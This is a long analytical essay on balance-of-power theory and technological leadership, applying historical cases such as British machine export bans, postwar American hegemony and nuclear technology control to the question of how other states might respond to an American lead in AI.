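Europe was lucky by comparison, because new powers kept entering from its edges. Russia and later the United States intervened when states in the middle of Europe were close to dominating it. No new power can enter from outside today, because the international system already covers the whole world.

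These cases are a serious problem for Waltz, though they may exaggerate how easily one state can come to dominate today. Qin and Assyria grew by absorbing their victims, but nationalism now makes foreign rule much harder to maintain than it was in 221 BCE, and nuclear weapons make conquering a great power almost unthinkable. Reviewing this book and three others in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Daniel Nexon concluded that the strong versions of the theory were inconsistent with the evidence. The evidence might still fit a weak version, in which anarchy pushes states to balance but their efforts often don't produce a balance.

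### Why no coalition formed after 1991

Levy and Thompson saw no need for a special explanation of why states did not form a coalition against the United States after the Cold War, because the United States was a sea power. Wohlforth and Walt both thought this did need a special explanation, but they disagreed about what had prevented a coalition.

Wohlforth's explanation rests on the size of the American lead. In the 2006 figures given earlier, the other six major powers together spent about half as much on their armed forces as the United States. A coalition of all six, including four American allies, would have had a slightly larger economy than the United States, by 54 percent to 46, but without Japan it would have had a smaller one. And a coalition is weaker than a single state with the same resources, because its members have to agree on a strategy and trust one another. Geography also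 made balancing harder, because Russia, China, Japan and Germany all have strong neighbours. Any of them that armed heavily against the distant United States would have frightened those neighbours first.

This reverses Waltz's prediction when one state's lead is very large. As a state grows stronger, others have more reason to balance against it, but past some point balancing would require greater sacrifices than they are willing to make.

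Walt's *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008) accepts that a single dominant state makes joint resistance harder, but gives more weight to how that state behaves. Walt expected other states to use soft balancing, and medium powers to seek alliances with one another to depend less on Washington. He also expected weaker states to ally often with the United States to get help against local enemies. He thought a real military coalition against the United States was unlikely unless it began a major effort to expand.

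In January 2026, Walt argued that this exception might now apply. He wrote that America's Cold War allies had stayed loyal after 1991 out of habit and caution, because American protection was a good bargain, and because Washington directed its worst behaviour at others. President Trump had since declared territorial ambitions towards Canada, Greenland and Panama, used tariffs to extract concessions, and threatened Denmark, an ally, with force. Walt took the responses of America's friends as early signs of balancing. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had announced a "new strategic partnership" in Beijing and then, at Davos, urged middle powers to combine. According to the Taipei Times (2026), which also saw Walt's theory at work, Carney wanted different coalitions for different issues, from trade pacts to new military alliances. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle Powers Take Center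 Stage* notes that Canada also signed a defence cooperation agreement with Denmark to secure the Arctic.

Walt named the condition long before 2026, which counts in his favour. But most of what he describes is closer to hedging than to balancing. A trade deal with China makes Canada less dependent on the United States without checking American military power. Walt also concedes that Britain, South Korea and the head of NATO first tried flattery and small concessions, and that moving away from Washington is costly and runs into the usual free-riding problem. Wohlforth would have predicted much of this. The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when the leading state becomes more threatening while remaining far stronger than the rest. If American threats continue and its former friends still only hedge, Wohlforth's explanation will look better. A military alliance that excluded the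 United States and planned against it would support Walt's.

### Is a lead in AI more like an army or a navy?

Levy and Thompson's explanation suggests that other governments would have reason to combine against the leader in AI, as European states did against Napoleon, if it could use AI to conquer them or bring them down. They would be more likely to complain but comply if it could only dominate their markets.

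Much of AI fits the naval pattern. A country whose firms and ministries rent American models may pay too much or lose access, but nobody can occupy its territory with those models, and it benefits from using them. Levy and Thompson add that sea powers have threatened one another more than they threatened land powers. By analogy, an American lead should worry China, the other country with a large AI industry, more than any other country. China would then build up its own AI, and few others would feel threatened enough to join it.

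AI that attacks computer networks or directs weapons is more like an army, but worse in that distance gives less protection against it. Walt gave distance as one reason for Europe's calm about American power. A model such as Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, works about as well against a country across the ocean as against a neighbour. It can't hold territory, but it might shut down an electricity grid or disrupt an army's communications before an invasion. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) expect AI to spread power among many states and companies, unless one great power or coalition keeps a foolproof offensive capability to itself. They consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so quickly.

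Britain's neighbours could count its soldiers and see that there were too few to conquer them. But a government that looks at an American AI model can't tell whether it will be used to process invoices or to break into the government's defence ministry, because the same model can often do both. The government has to judge by what it believes the United States intends. Perceived intentions may therefore matter even more for AI than they did for fleets and armies, so American restraint could decide whether other states combine against the United States.

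### What would count as balancing in AI

Almost every government now says it wants more AI of its own, and most would say so even if no country were ahead. Buying chips is therefore not evidence of balancing. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it is aimed at checking the leading state, and governments seldom announce such an aim. A practical sign of this aim is that a government accepts a real disadvantage to be independent of the leader, for example by paying more for chips or using a weaker model when it could have had the leader's. In the table, the leader is the United States because it has the strongest models.

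| Response | What would count in AI | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | A state pays for its own chips, data centres and frontier models in order to match the leader or resist its pressure, or copies the leader's methods for that purpose | Companies investing for profit; data centres that run on the leader's chips and models and that the leader could shut down |
| External balancing | Several states pool computing power, models or money, or jointly threaten to withhold something the leader needs, so as to limit its power | Joint statements; research exchanges; a shared project that also depends on the leader |
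| Bandwagoning | A state adopts the leader's chips and models, follows its export controls, and gives up alternatives that it could have kept | Buying the best product on the market |
| Hedging | A state uses the leader's systems but pays to keep a substitute ready, such as an open-weight model on computers it controls | Having several suppliers that all depend on the leader |

A state may be passing the buck if it relies on somebody else's effort to catch up, for instance by using Chinese open-weight models without building anything itself. Regulation aimed at American AI companies would be soft balancing only if its purpose was to reduce American power. Rules that apply equally to domestic firms, and that a government would want anyway to protect privacy or children, don't qualify.

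Alliances with the United States against China are the hardest to classify. A country that fears China and therefore joins American export controls is balancing in Walt's sense, because it is acting against the state it finds more threatening. By the stricter rule of Kaufman and colleagues, it is bandwagoning, because it has sided with the leader. Observers could tell which motive matters more by watching what the country does if its fear of China fades while the American lead remains.

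## How a technological lead grows, spreads and is lost

How other states respond to a leader depends partly on how long they expect its lead to last. Gilpin expected technology to spread until another state could challenge the leader, and Waltz expected rivals to copy whatever worked. Neither theory specifies how quickly this happens, although a lead of eighty years is very different from one of three months. Britain is a useful first case because it had a long lead and spent more than a century trying to protect it by law.

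### Britain's attempt to keep its machines at home

Britain's share of the world's manufactured goods rose from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 19.9 percent in 1860, according to the table in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Much of the early growth came from cotton, where Richard Arkwright's water-powered machines spun thread far faster than people could by hand.

Other governments wanted British techniques. *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from the industrial heritage network ERIH, describes how John Holker spent several decades collecting tools and samples for the French government and persuading experienced English workmen to move to France. Holker was a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings.

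Parliament responded with bans. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces them through a series of Acts beginning in 1695. An Act of 1718 punished anyone who enticed skilled workers abroad. Later Acts covered machinery for making cotton, iron and steel, and a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned that these Acts also applied to separate parts, models and plans. Half of any fine went to whoever brought the case.

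Samuel Slater spent almost seven years in a Derbyshire mill learning how Arkwright's machines worked. In 1789 he sailed secretly for America, where some state legislatures were offering rewards for the design, according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago* (2025). The National Park Service's *Slater Mill* reports that Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had spinning machines, but they didn't work. Slater decided that they never would and built new ones with local mechanics. The new machines were running by December 1790, about twenty years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. Building them took both Slater's knowledge and a town with good toolmakers.

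In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop determined artisans from leaving Britain. The ban on emigration was even keeping some of them abroad, because they thought they had committed a crime by leaving and were afraid to come home. The committee's resolutions, printed in the parliamentary record, Hansard, called for repeal, and Parliament lifted the ban that year.

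Britain's ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843, with more and more exceptions. According to Hansard, when William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, asked the House of Commons to abolish the ban, he explained how exporters got round it. They shipped machines in pieces, often through the coastal trade. Customs officers sometimes seized a few pieces, but these were worthless without the rest, so the owners bought them back for almost nothing and exported them anyway. The list of banned machines was also out of date and omitted valuable new ones.

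The ban did make machinery more expensive abroad. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers had paid 50 percent more than British ones when they relied on smuggling, and still paid 20 to 30 percent more after other countries began making their own machines. But by one estimate machinery made up at most 5 percent of the cost of finished cloth, so paying 50 percent more for machines raised that cost by at most 2.5 percent.

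Britain's ban on exporting machinery also created competitors. Belgian machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. When Britain relaxed the ban on cotton machinery, Zurich's machine-makers stopped making it. Gladstone was arguing for a bill, and some of his evidence came from British machine-makers who wanted to export, but Jeremy, who worked from government records, agrees that the ban became steadily harder to enforce.

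*Unstable Diffusion*, a 2025 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the ban helped American machine-makers in the same way, but offers no figures. The evidence from France is better. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* finds that, during the Napoleonic Wars, mechanised cotton spinning expanded more in French regions that were better protected from British trade. That study is about competition from British goods, not access to British machines, but in both cases manufacturers grew because British rivals could not reach their customers.

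The table shows how long the United States and Germany took to catch up. It combines Macmillan's figures for total manufacturing with the economic historian Paul Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, which Macmillan also reproduces. The index sets Britain in 1900 at 100.

| Measure | Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
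| | 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| | 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| | 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| Industrialisation per head | 1830 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| | 1860 | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| | 1900 | 100 | 69 | 52 |
| | 1913 | 115 | 126 | 85 |

Britain's lead grew between 1830 and 1860, the period in which Parliament lifted the ban on exporting machinery. Its level of industrialisation per head rose from 1.8 to three times the American level, and from 2.8 to more than four times the German level. The bans had failed to keep the technology secret, but foreigners who had the machines still took two more generations to catch up.

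### Leading sectors or wide adoption

Gilpin thought that a state rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, which scholars call leading sectors. George Modelski and William Thompson developed this idea in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). In their account, the country that pioneers a new industry has few competitors at first and makes very large profits, which pay for a navy and influence abroad. Profits shrink as other countries learn to make the same things. Britain led in cotton and iron, then railways. It lost its position because it did not lead in the next industries, such as steel, chemicals and electrical equipment.

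The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that diffusion matters most, especially how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology through its own economy. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, raise productivity across the many industries that adopt them. Their diffusion usually takes decades. At first, factory owners often used one large electric motor to drive the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven, and they gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

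The two explanations lead to different predictions, which Ding checks against history. If leading sectors decide who rises, the advantage should come early, go to the country with the best inventors, and show up in a few spectacular industries. If diffusion decides it, the advantage should come late, go to the country with the most people able to use the technology, and show up in many industries at once.

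In explaining the first Industrial Revolution, Ding gives less weight to cotton than most writers do and more to iron machinery, which mechanics could adapt to one trade after another. French science was as good as Britain's, and France had excellent schools for an engineering elite. Britain's advantage was its large number of ordinary mechanics who could install, mend and improve machines.

The late nineteenth century is Ding's best case. Germany had the strongest chemical industry in the world and made most of its synthetic dyes, so by leading-sector reasoning it was a good candidate to overtake Britain. In Bairoch's figures, however, the United States was ahead of Britain by 1913 and Germany was not. Ding argues that this was because American firms were the best at using machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Techniques developed for guns spread to sewing machines, then to bicycles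 and cars. American universities were behind German ones in science, but they trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and the profession agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws. Ding argues that electricity can't explain the American rise because most of its effect on productivity came after 1914.

His third case is Japan, which led in consumer electronics and for a time in memory chips but did not overtake the United States. In a statistical comparison of more recent data, he also finds that countries better at training software engineers adopted computers faster.

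Three cases are not many, and the American one has other possible explanations, such as abundant coal, iron and land, and the largest domestic market in the world. General-purpose technologies are also much easier to identify in hindsight than while they are spreading. Ding explains long-run economic leadership, but that isn't the only thing other states worry about. Germany had not reached Britain's level of industrialisation per head by 1914, but it was strong enough to fight Britain, France and Russia at once.

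If Ding is right, the number of months between the best American and Chinese models matters less than how many hospitals, factories and offices in each country use AI well. Beijing's effort to spread cheap models across its economy roughly fits his theory, but Ding has doubted that China can do it. In a 2023 article, he found that China ranked about 14th in the world on average across measures of innovation, but only about 47th across measures of adoption. Those rankings predate ChatGPT, and a government can improve adoption by making it a priority.

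### Why advanced weapons have become harder to copy

Prussia's rivals copied its universal conscription within a few years of its victories over Austria and France. Modern weapons are much harder to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2018) shows this by comparing two challengers, Germany and China. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China's attempt to match American stealth fighters went much more slowly, despite foreign investment, huge volumes of trade and computer espionage.

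In *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, an interview with Gady (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli explain why stolen designs are not enough to build an advanced fighter. A fighter contains hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one, such as an impurity in a turbine blade, can destroy the aircraft. Components also affect one another, so even a perfectly made part can corrode because of the metal next to it. Stolen designs leave out much of what engineers need to know, because many of the details exist only as experience spread across thousands of people. In 2019, Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

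Chinese-made engines have since replaced the Russian ones in the J-20 stealth fighter. This fits reasonably well with the Gillis' argument that imitation had become slow and expensive, not impossible. Their confidence about drones has held up less well. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that fears of drone wars already looked "surreal" because reliable drones were so hard to build and operate. Both sides in Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers, so complexity protects the leader only where a simpler weapon can't do much of the same job.

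Some parts of AI are hard to copy and others are easy. The most advanced chips are like jet engines, because making them takes thousands of steps and years of practice, and drawings alone are not enough to produce them. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it has a finished product that works as well as the original, given the right software and enough computers. Someone who steals a fighter's blueprints still has to build the aircraft. But stealing a model does not give the thief the ability to train the next one, which still takes chips and people who know how.

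### Could an AI lead compound?

So far, follower countries have always had time to catch up. They could take twenty years to get a spinning mill running, or forty to build a jet engine, because the leader was not pulling away faster than they could learn. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether AI could change this, though he describes his conclusions as tentative.

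Davidson assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, has been developed and that robots can do physical work. At present, a country that doubles its output doesn't thereby double its workforce. With AGI and robots, it could do so by spending the extra output on more computers and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy became larger, which Davidson calls superexponential growth. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

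Two economies that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size forever. This isn't true if larger economies grow faster. Davidson uses the formula

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. At any moment, the economy's growth rate is k times its current output.

If two economies start at 60 and 40, with k = 0.001, the larger initially grows at 6 percent per period and the smaller at 4 percent. After 15 periods, the larger produces 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the smaller produces 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

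| Period | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% | 10% |

Not much happens for ten periods, and then the leader pulls away. The formula makes the leader's output infinite shortly before period 17, which is impossible, so the formula is useful only until something else limits growth. Davidson calculates that output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all the world's output. He thinks robots and computers could eventually double in weeks.

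The follower in this example stays 8.3 periods behind the leader. It reaches 60, the leader's starting point, after 8.3 periods and then repeats the leader's path with the same delay. Its share still collapses because the leader grows more and more in each 8.3-period span, so a constant time lag can hide a widening gap.

Davidson goes through four objections, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely grow somewhat like a single economy, so what counts is the size of the bloc. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If the other 75 percent traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. Davidson thinks the United States could get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar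 rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Eight times 25 percent is impossible, but if American output rose from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, its share would be 73 percent.)

The comparison with Britain makes the leader's prospects look better than they are, because Britain started from very little. Even in 1880 it made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. The argument is more convincing for the United States and its allies together, who already have more than half of world output. But the allies would then have to agree, and they may have different views about which countries should outgrow others.

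Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The United States could not make advanced chips without foreign factories and machines. Davidson replies that the country might accept a temporary loss. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so, and would soon recover. It could also decouple slowly, or use the threat of decoupling to get a favourable trade deal. The argument for accepting a temporary loss depends on the damage being equal. In the example of 60 and 40, if the leader's output fell to a third and the follower's only to two thirds, the leader would have 20 and the follower about 27, leaving the leader with the smaller economy just as size began to matter most.

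Davidson finds diffusion the most serious objection, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, it published a graph showing the effect, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers can also take apart the chips and robots they buy, and train their own models on the output of the leader's models. A government could forbid sales, but American companies would lose revenue and Chinese companies might take their customers.

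Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. Davidson imagines an American AI instructing workers in Germany on how to build robots with German machines. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. He concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try it.

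A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that diffusion would slow a great deal once AI systems did the research, because spies recruit people and no people would know the secrets. In Slater's day, thousands of mill workers knew the secret. This is a good argument about research secrets, but it doesn't apply to the German robots, which spread because companies sell them.

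The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. Of 100 equally rich people, 51 could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away. Waltz would probably have given the objection more weight, because allies under anarchy have nobody to enforce such commitments.

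Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other states would use force to stop a country from pulling ahead, but he does consider how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If it became possible to use the rest, a country that then had 90 percent of the world economy might claim most of it before anyone else caught up. This could make an existing lead permanent, but it would create a new one only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

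### How long AI leads last

Davidson's argument is about a future with AGI, but an early version of the same loop may be present in AI research now, because AI can already do part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers only one company.

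The rise is very fast, but the work people still do limits its effect. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. A laboratory could therefore gain far more from automating the last tenth of the work a few months before its rivals than from all its earlier automation. These figures leave out computing power, which the AI systems would still need to run their experiments.

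The lag between closed and open-weight models does not yet suggest that followers are falling too far behind to catch up. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the best Chinese open-weight model is far shorter than the twenty years before Slater's machines ran, though other measures give several months. But as the earlier example shows, the same lag can mean a small or large gap in capability, depending on how fast capability grows. A developer three months behind has 84 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 12.5 percent if it doubles every month.

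One reason the gap stays small is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A supplier with millions of customers struggles to inspect every exchange, much as Gladstone's customs officers could not open every parcel. It can check its users more strictly, but it makes its money by selling the same answers that a rival could train on. Distillation can keep a laboratory close behind the leader, but it does not give the laboratory a way to get ahead, because it requires a better model to learn from.

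The distribution of computing power favours the United States much more clearly. Pilz and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their sample and China about 15 percent, though the sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the number of systems a country can run, which depends on chips, will matter as much as the number of scientists it has. Measured by computing power, the American starting share is already well above the half that Davidson's argument requires. However, TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, so the United States does not fully control its supply of new ones.

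The lead in models looks short, and it seems to rest on a much longer lead in hardware. Models spread in months because people can learn from a product that is on sale to everyone. Chips spread slowly for the reasons Gilli and Gilli gave for jet engines. The hardware lead will matter more if progress continues to depend on huge amounts of computing power, but it could stop mattering quite suddenly if somebody finds a way to train top models cheaply.

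### Forecasts of concentration and diffusion

Foreign-policy experts disagree about whether the ability to develop frontier AI will be concentrated or spread widely. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey with 362 responses, collected between April and June 2026. Respondents gave their forecasts for 2035 on a sliding scale from two or three developers to dozens, including states and private groups. Forty-six percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion.

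Only 10 percent gave an answer near the middle of the scale, so the average hides a deep split. Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the two groups disagree about how the technology will develop. One expects models to keep improving as developers add data and computing power, so that frontier models stay too expensive for most. The other expects new methods or chips to make powerful models small and cheap.

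The narrow majority for diffusion also depends heavily on older respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. Excluding the oldest group reverses the result, with about 57 percent of the remaining respondents expecting concentration. The respondents were mostly members of the Council, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. More respondents knew international relations well than knew AI well. The survey shows how divided this community is, but it is not much use as a forecast.

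The survey also asked what could change the outcome. More than 60 percent thought that a government takeover of a leading laboratory, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI. More than 65 percent thought that a major open model release, or a coalition of poorer countries that pooled computing power, would spread it. Most of these events are political decisions, so an expert who predicts the technology correctly could still be wrong about 2035 if, for example, a government nationalised a company.

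Pavel and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out eight scenarios instead of a forecast in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). They treat the centralisation of AGI development as one of the main influences on who gains from it. If a few tightly controlled projects develop AGI, either the United States or a rival could gain a large advantage. If many developers succeed, power could spread to more states, to companies and to smaller groups, and no government would have much control over the result.

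Both the survey and the scenarios concentrate on who builds the most advanced AI. Ding's work suggests asking separately who uses it, and the answers may differ. Two or three American companies could develop the only frontier models while factory owners in Germany, India and Brazil got rich by using them, as in Davidson's example of the robots. Wealth would then be spread widely, but those owners would depend on models that somebody in the United States could switch off.

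## The American settlement after 1945 and the control of nuclear technology

Wealth spread in much this way after 1945. Western Europe and Japan rebuilt their industries until their firms could compete with American ones, while the United States kept control of a few things these allies could not do without. This arrangement is a form of decentralisation, in which allies keep their own governments, industries and regional groupings, and the leading state holds a few functions that they cannot replace.

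### What each side got

Between 1948 and 1951 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall aid. Britain received about $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion and West Germany $1.4 billion. The aid equaled only 2 or 3 percent of the recipients' national income over those years. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argue that the money was too little to explain Europe's recovery, and that the conditions attached to it mattered more. Washington pressed governments to balance their budgets, free prices and draw up joint recovery plans. A government that received a grant generally had to deposit the same value of its own currency in a special account, and needed American approval to spend it.

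Access to the American market was probably worth more in the long run. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, describes how it induced other states to join GATT, because Washington offered lower tariffs to governments that followed the agreement's rules. During the 1950s the United States even let Western European countries discriminate against American exports while they were short of dollars. Thousands of European managers, engineers and trade unionists toured American factories to learn how they worked. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 committed the United States to help defend Western Europe. A 1951 treaty gave it bases in Japan, and a revised treaty in 1960 explicitly committed it to defend the country.

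The allies kept elected governments, some of which followed policies that Washington disliked, such as nationalising industries. Dobson and Marsh write in *US Europe 1950–89* that American policymakers could not topple "inconvenient" leaders in Western Europe or build client states there. With Washington's encouragement, the Europeans also set up institutions that excluded the United States, beginning with a common authority for coal and steel in 1951. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council in November 1955 that he wanted Western Europe to become "a third great power bloc", so that the United States could "sit back and relax somewhat". Skogmar (1999) quotes these remarks in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* but doubts that Washington wanted a bloc strong enough to leave NATO.

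The allies could not replace American military protection, certain technologies, or the dollar, which foreign governments could exchange for gold until 1971. The Suez crisis showed how the United States could use this dependence on the dollar. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in invading Egypt, against American wishes, and investors began to sell pounds. Washington would not support the pound or let Britain borrow from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw, which it soon did. France was less vulnerable because it had arranged credit from the Fund just before the invasion, but it could not continue alone.

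### Consent or dependence

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry explains why a state as strong as the United States would offer such terms. A state that has just won a great war knows its advantage will shrink, while weaker states fear it will either dominate or abandon them. So the winner accepts rules and institutions that limit what it can do, and in return the weaker states accept an order that suits the winner and may outlast its lead. The winner then has less need to force others to comply. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such promises more credibly than other states because foreigners can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them.

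The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad put more weight on what Europeans wanted. In *Empire by Invitation?* (1986), he argued that American expansion after the war was more striking than the Soviet Union's, and that Western European governments had asked for much of it. Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pressed for an Atlantic alliance while many in Washington were still reluctant.

The historian John Krige's *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006) examines the same relationship in science. It describes how American officials and foundations paid to rebuild European science and tried to make it more like American science. Krige calls the result "consensual hegemony". Gordin's (2007) review highlights Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who disliked the dominance of Paris and used the foundation's money to build up molecular biology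 elsewhere in France. Americans also helped to establish CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, partly to give European science a Western and liberal character. European scientists negotiated over these plans, and many of them wanted the same things. Gordin found the book persuasive but thought it neglected Japan, where the Americans had tighter control, and said too little about the German scientists whom the United States had taken for its own weapons programmes.

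Allies that agree with the leader and allies that have no choice behave alike until they want something different from the leader, so the best evidence of whether they consented comes from cases where an ally refused. In the early 1950s Washington wanted France to put its forces into a European army that would include Germans. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if France did not ratify the treaty, and Skogmar cites a description of the pressure as "blackmail and sometimes bribery". The French parliament rejected the treaty anyway in August 1954. Washington did not carry out its threat, and accepted a British plan to bring West Germany into NATO instead. France could refuse American demands without unbearable consequences, which suggests consent, but Britain could not do the same at Suez.

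Nuclear technology is a harder test of Ikenberry's account than trade, because the United States accepted very few limits on itself in the nuclear field. Nuclear technology also caused disputes with allies for more than twenty years, and the allies responded in different ways.

### How Britain lost access

Britain had helped to build the first atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. They also agreed to share research fully, but to decide case by case what information to exchange about large plants. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum apparently written for a summit in 1953, records that the two leaders agreed in September 1944 to continue "full collaboration" after the defeat of Japan, and that President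 Truman signed a statement in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that these words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him they meant anything more.

American officials also worried about helping to build such a reactor in a country so exposed to attack. And they argued that the United Nations Charter would require them to register a new agreement with Britain, which could disrupt the talks on international control of atomic energy.

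Those talks were about the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites one study which concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That view is understandable, since the United States would have kept its knowledge of how to make a bomb while other countries gave up the chance to learn. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

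Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any country. Most members did not know about the secret wartime promises to Britain. The UK Defence Journal reports that the Act came into force on 1 January 1947 and cut off both Britain and Canada. Bevin had told colleagues that Britain must have a bomb with a Union Jack on it. According to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*, Britain began planning its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it off Australia on 3 October 1952.

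Uranium ore was the one thing Britain still had that the United States needed. Under a July 1946 arrangement, the two countries divided new ore equally. Britain's share piled up because its programme had hardly started, while American plants ran short. In January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have most of the ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with Britain's formal say over the use of the bomb. In return Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, although the United States could still limit what it shared. Arneson admits that the exchange was more restrictive than the British wanted.

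### Fuel without the technology to make it

By 1953 it was clear that secrecy would not keep other countries from developing nuclear technology. That December, Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes a modest precedent from the late 1940s, when the United States gave friendly countries radioactive isotopes for medicine and research to win "hearts and minds".

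One technology, uranium enrichment, stayed secret. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction and makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. American reactors needed fuel with a higher proportion, and uranium bombs need a much higher one. Enrichment was extremely expensive at the time. In 1956 the American plants used about 12 percent of the electricity the country generated, by Skogmar's figures.

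France wanted a plant of its own, for both power and weapons. At the end of 1954 it asked Britain for the technology, and the British were very interested because they hoped to sell reactors in return. In February 1955 they had to refuse because the United States objected and its agreements with Britain restricted what either could pass to other countries. France then hoped that its neighbours would help pay for a plant through Euratom, the atomic energy community that six European states were negotiating alongside the Common Market.

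The United States strongly supported Euratom. *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon* (Krige, 2008) argues that the State Department used American nuclear dominance to divert French and German resources into civilian power under a supranational body. Dulles wanted to tie West Germany to the West, and thought that one inspected community would be safer than six national programmes. So the United States offered the community more help than its members could get separately.

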